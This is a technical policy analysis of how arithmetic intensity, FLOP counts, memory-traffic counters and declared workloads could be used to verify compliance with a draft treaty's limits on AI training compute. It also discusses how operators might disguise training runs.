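A run that trains a 70-billion-weight model with Adam on 180 tokens per step, or about 135 words, would have an intensity of 30 FLOP per byte by the earlier estimate of T/6. That is slightly below the 33 for Llama 3 70B when it decodes for 64 users with 8,192 tokens of context each. On 16 H100s, each training step would move about 2.5 TB, which takes at least 47 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take less than 5 milliseconds. A verifier's counters would therefore show a memory-bound workload, although every step includes a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

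It is uncertain how much such a model would learn. Marek and colleagues found that small batches worked well, but they tested smaller models and longer sequences than this run uses. Passages of 180 tokens couldn't teach a model to use long contexts. The run might be a poor way to train, but it would still be training under the draft treaty. Some commercially sensible training, such as reinforcement learning with long answers, also has low average intensity.

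A company could also use the same model to screen documents of 4,000 tokens each. The model reads a document and answers "yes" or "no", so there is only prefill and the intensity is well above 1,000. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of peak could screen about 490,000 documents a day. On 10,000 H100s, the service would perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is 34 times the draft treaty's limit on training runs, but it would be legal because the weights never change.

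A verifier who used the ridge point as the dividing line would flag the screening service and clear the training run.

### What low intensity costs the operator

The obvious reply is that nobody would want to train this way. At 30 FLOP per byte, an H100 can reach at most

30 × 3.35 TB/s ≈ 100 TFLOP/s

which is a tenth of its peak. The 16 chips that would need two years at peak speed to reach 10^24 FLOP would need about twenty.

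Ordinary training doesn't run at peak speed, however. Llama 3 405B reached about 40%, or roughly 400 TFLOP/s per chip. A memory-bound run can't use all of the bandwidth either, and NVIDIA gives about 80% as the practical maximum. The following comparison uses both figures:

| Training intensity (FLOP per byte) | Highest speed at 80% of bandwidth (TFLOP/s) | Time needed compared with ordinary training |
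|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 4.9 times as long |
| 60 | 161 | 2.5 times as long |
| 100 | 268 | 1.5 times as long |
| 150 | 402 | about the same |

Waiting for the network would add to these times, so the real slowdowns would probably be larger. But the table shows that the slowdown depends on the site's genuine inference. If inference averages 30, training has to become about five times slower to match it. If inference averages 120, as in the earlier example of Mistral-7B with 258 sequences, the slowdown could be as small as a quarter. As operators get better at using their chips for inference, the slowdown shrinks and provides less protection.

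The size of the run matters too. At 80 TFLOP/s per chip, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks instead of three days. A government that had decided to break an agreement could easily wait that long. On the same chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years instead of ten months, by which time the model might be obsolete. Scher and Thiergart consider a milder case, in which training drops from 40% to 20% utilization to match inference and takes twice as long. They think this slowdown might not deter a state.

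Inference operators benefit from high intensity because their chips do more work per hour, and prompt processing and large-batch generation are already common. A verifier who sees a high reading therefore has many innocent explanations to rule out. A low reading has fewer consequences for honest operators, and it puts an upper limit on how much arithmetic the chips can have done.

### An upper limit on training compute

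A chip can't move more bytes than its memory bandwidth allows. If its average intensity is known, so is the largest number of operations it can have performed:

total FLOPs ≤ intensity × memory bandwidth × number of chips × time

For 10,000 H100s at 30 FLOP per byte over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), this gives

30 × 3.35 × 10^12 × 10,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This limit covers everything the chips did, so it also covers any training among it. It doesn't depend on the verifier's ability to recognize training. It changes with intensity as follows:

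| Average intensity (FLOP per byte) | Most FLOPs that 10,000 H100s could perform in 100 days | Shortest time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 × 10^24 | 35 days |
| 30 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 12 days |
| 100 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 days |
| 295 or more | 8.5 × 10^25 | 1.2 days |

Whether such a limit is useful depends on the rule. Under the EU's AI Act, extra obligations begin at 10^25 FLOP, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A trustworthy reading of 30 would show that nobody had trained a model of that size from scratch on these chips during the 100 days. It wouldn't show compliance with the draft treaty, whose threshold is about a ninth of the result. To show that, the average intensity would have to be below 3.5, which almost no efficient service could manage. For a site with 1,000 chips, a reading of 30 would be just low enough to show compliance with the treaty.

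Tensor activity doesn't reveal the number format, so a verifier who couldn't rule out 8-bit arithmetic would have to double the limit to 1.7 × 10^25. The limit also applies only to the monitored chips and period, so the verifier has to add up the results for any sites that could be working together. Scher and Thiergart expect that large runs will become possible across many smaller data centres, such as twenty with 5,000 chips each.

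The draft treaty's provision for slowing chips down would achieve much the same thing without taking any readings. But a cap at a tenth of peak arithmetic would also slow the screening service to a quarter of its usual speed.

Power measurements give a weaker limit of the same kind. In their A100 study, Kimpson and colleagues found that a schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the chip's declared capacity. The limit fell to 5.9% only under their most favourable assumptions, such as that the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions.

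### Counting operations directly

A verifier who has a trustworthy intensity reading must already have counted the FLOPs, because intensity is FLOPs divided by bytes moved. That count gives a better limit on total compute than the intensity does. If the 10,000 chips at 30 FLOP per byte used only half of their bandwidth, they performed 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half as much as the calculation from intensity allows. A direct count also works for chips with high intensity. The screening service, for example, would have a small total if it ran for only an hour a day.

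*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach compute accounting. The chip would meter its own activity and sign the measurements with a secret key stored on it, so a verifier could confirm where they came from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the H100's existing counters as the cheapest starting point but also the weakest against a determined operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

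More secure designs would need new hardware. The same paper describes one that would spread 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add less than 1% to an H100's transistor count. The paper cites estimates that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several independent measurements, because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently. Memory traffic could be one of these measurements even if the verifier never calculated arithmetic intensity. *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes an attempt to estimate training FLOPs from power, memory bandwidth use and traffic between chips, without access to the code. The test used two older V100 GPUs and sample training jobs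 with 88 combinations of settings. Unlike a direct count, such an estimate depends on the hidden work resembling the sample jobs.

A FLOP count can clear a site that did too little arithmetic for a prohibited run, but it can't show that a busy site trained anything. To clear a busy site, the verifier has to account for most of what its chips did. In Scher and Thiergart's version of compute accounting, the operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Low arithmetic intensity readings would help, since a chip at 30 FLOP per byte counts as at most a tenth of a chip at peak speed. But the accounts will never balance exactly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared as 10^25 FLOP that takes 1.5 × 10^25 because the software repeats calculations to save memory.

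### Checking a declared workload

Arithmetic intensity is more informative when the operator has to declare what the chips are doing. The verifier can then use the declared model dimensions, batch size and token counts to predict both the FLOPs and the bytes moved, and compare each prediction with the counters.

Suppose an operator declares that a server with eight H100s only decodes, and that other chips handle prefill. In one hour it generated 15 million tokens with Llama 3 70B, processing 64 sequences at a time with an average context of 8,192 tokens. The formula for a whole pass predicts the figures in the "declared" column below. The other columns show invented readings and the part of them that the declaration doesn't explain.

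| Over one hour | Declared | Measured | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (10^18 FLOPs) | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Memory traffic (petabytes) | 73.1 | 74.3 | 1.2 |
| Compute utilization | 8.5% | 12% | 3.5 points |
| Bandwidth utilization | 75.7% | 77% | 1.3 points |
| Intensity (FLOP per byte) | 33 | 46 | about 800 |

An average of 46 is still typical of decode, so a verifier who compared it only with the ridge point would see nothing wrong. The comparison with the declaration shows that the server did about 40% more arithmetic than expected with hardly any more memory traffic, so the extra work must have been mostly compute-bound. It might be prefill that the operator forgot to declare, or training, and the verifier would have to ask for an explanation.

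Even this small discrepancy could hide a large run. If all 1,250 servers at a site with 10,000 chips had the same discrepancy for 100 days, the unexplained arithmetic would total about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the draft treaty's limit. To rule out a violation at such a site, the verifier would have to account for compute utilization to within about 1.2 percentage points. In Pedersen and colleagues' controlled tests, counter readings were usually within two points of the true value. Random errors would partly cancel out over 100 days, but a consistent error, such as a wrong allowance for padding, would not.

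The unexplained intensity is even more sensitive to errors, because it is calculated from small differences between large numbers. If the true bandwidth utilization were 78% instead of 77%, the estimate would drop from about 800 to about 460. The verifier should therefore treat the estimate as a rough guide to what the extra work might be.

#### Confirming the declaration

The comparison also depends on the operator's own account of its work. An operator who exaggerated the number of tokens would raise the prediction and could run undeclared work without exceeding it. The verifier therefore needs a separate way to confirm that the declared work took place.

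One way is to rerun a random sample of it. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this can be a very strict test. Rounding errors usually make GPU results look slightly random, but Cankaya found that repeated runs matched in every bit when they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among chips. The exceptions were runs that used a few kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the operator would only have to record the batch size for each pass.

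The rounding errors help to check the operator's declaration. Changing the batch size usually changed the errors, so they might reveal that an operator had processed extra sequences without reporting them. But in decode, some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and in prefill, batch size stopped affecting the results for sequences of more than about 4,000 tokens. The check is therefore weakest for long prompts, where a high intensity reading is also least informative.

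A verifier can confirm the declared work by rerunning it, but the rerun can't show that the chip did nothing else. The counters measure everything the chip did without identifying it, so the verifier can subtract the confirmed work from the total and concentrate on the remainder.

#### Comparing with earlier recordings

The check that Kimpson tested on a GPU's supply current also compares a chip's behavior with its declared work, but it uses earlier recordings of that work instead of a calculated prediction. Incomplete recordings can cause it to fail without warning. In one test, the model learned only from recordings of decode, while the recordings used to set the alarm threshold also included idle time. The model rated idle time as so unusual that the threshold ended up too high. The check then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed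 the mistake.

Kimpson suggests testing the monitor on known training. The properly prepared monitor flagged every window, while the faulty one flagged 0.17% of them. This test wouldn't expose every problem, because a monitor can flag ordinary training and still miss a disguised run. Calculating a prediction from the model's dimensions requires no such recordings, but it does require accurate batch sizes and token counts.

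### Disagreement about workload classification

Researchers have not settled how much an agreement could rely on such evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether signatures in processor utilization could reliably separate training, inference and other work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated workload classification as ready for use where operators cooperate, citing classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. It also said that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion. Later studies have begun to do so, with mixed detection rates.

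O'Gara and colleagues suggest that steady utilization near the peak could help identify frontier training, along with the number of chips and their communication patterns. Utilization is probably the weakest of these signs, because large training runs often use less than half of their chips' arithmetic capacity, while chips dedicated to prefill can run steadily at high utilization.

Scher and Thiergart are sceptical about general classifiers but optimistic about matching known workloads. They propose that inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that a chip is running an approved workload and record its power use, network traffic or other activity. After that, inspectors would check only that the activity still matches. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within two years and think it might work even against capable opponents. They cite the success of earlier classifiers,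 although nobody had tried to deceive those, and the correctly labelled examples that inspectors could collect from the operator's own systems. They also expect many AI chips to run fairly few inference workloads, each of which could have its own signature.

They are less sure how narrowly to define a workload, which matters because arithmetic intensity can vary widely for a single model. At 8,192 tokens of context, decoding with Llama 3 70B has an intensity of 8 in a batch of 8 sequences and 33 in a batch of 64. An agent service running the same model could go from about 45 to more than 1,000 when its caches expire. A signature for "inference with Llama 3 70B" would have to allow that whole range, so a lot of other work could fit it too. A useful signature would also have to specify the batch size, the context length and the amount of cached input, and inspectors would need to update it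 as traffic changed.

Scher and Thiergart think limiting the network connections between groups of chips is more promising. Large-scale training usually has to exchange gradients between groups, while inference only has to send and receive text. They estimate that gradients need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as text. If new methods cut gradient traffic by a factor of 10,000, gradients would still need about 150 times as much. This margin is much wider than the one arithmetic intensity offers, and an operator can't close it just by accepting slower arithmetic. But the limit wouldn't stop a training run that fits within one group. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it could lose its value if most training computation went into generating synthetic data.

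*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises this concern more broadly, warning that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Models can become more capable by using more computation when they answer, without further training, and developers can adapt existing models with much less computation than the original training took. The paper also warns about the signatures of training and inference converging, which is already happening with arithmetic intensity. Latent attention and speculative decoding bring decode closer to the ridge point, and long reinforcement learning runs consist mostly of decode.

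*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* goes further and rejects totals as a basis for verification, arguing that neither a model's total training FLOPs nor the split between training and inference reveals enough about whether a country is secretly developing AI. It calls for evidence about each workload, plus separate safeguards against hidden ones. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the upper limit alone, since reinforcement learning well below 10^24 FLOP can improve a model considerably. It is a weaker objection to using FLOP and byte counts as one of those safeguards, because a record of individual workloads can't reveal the ones an operator leaves out.
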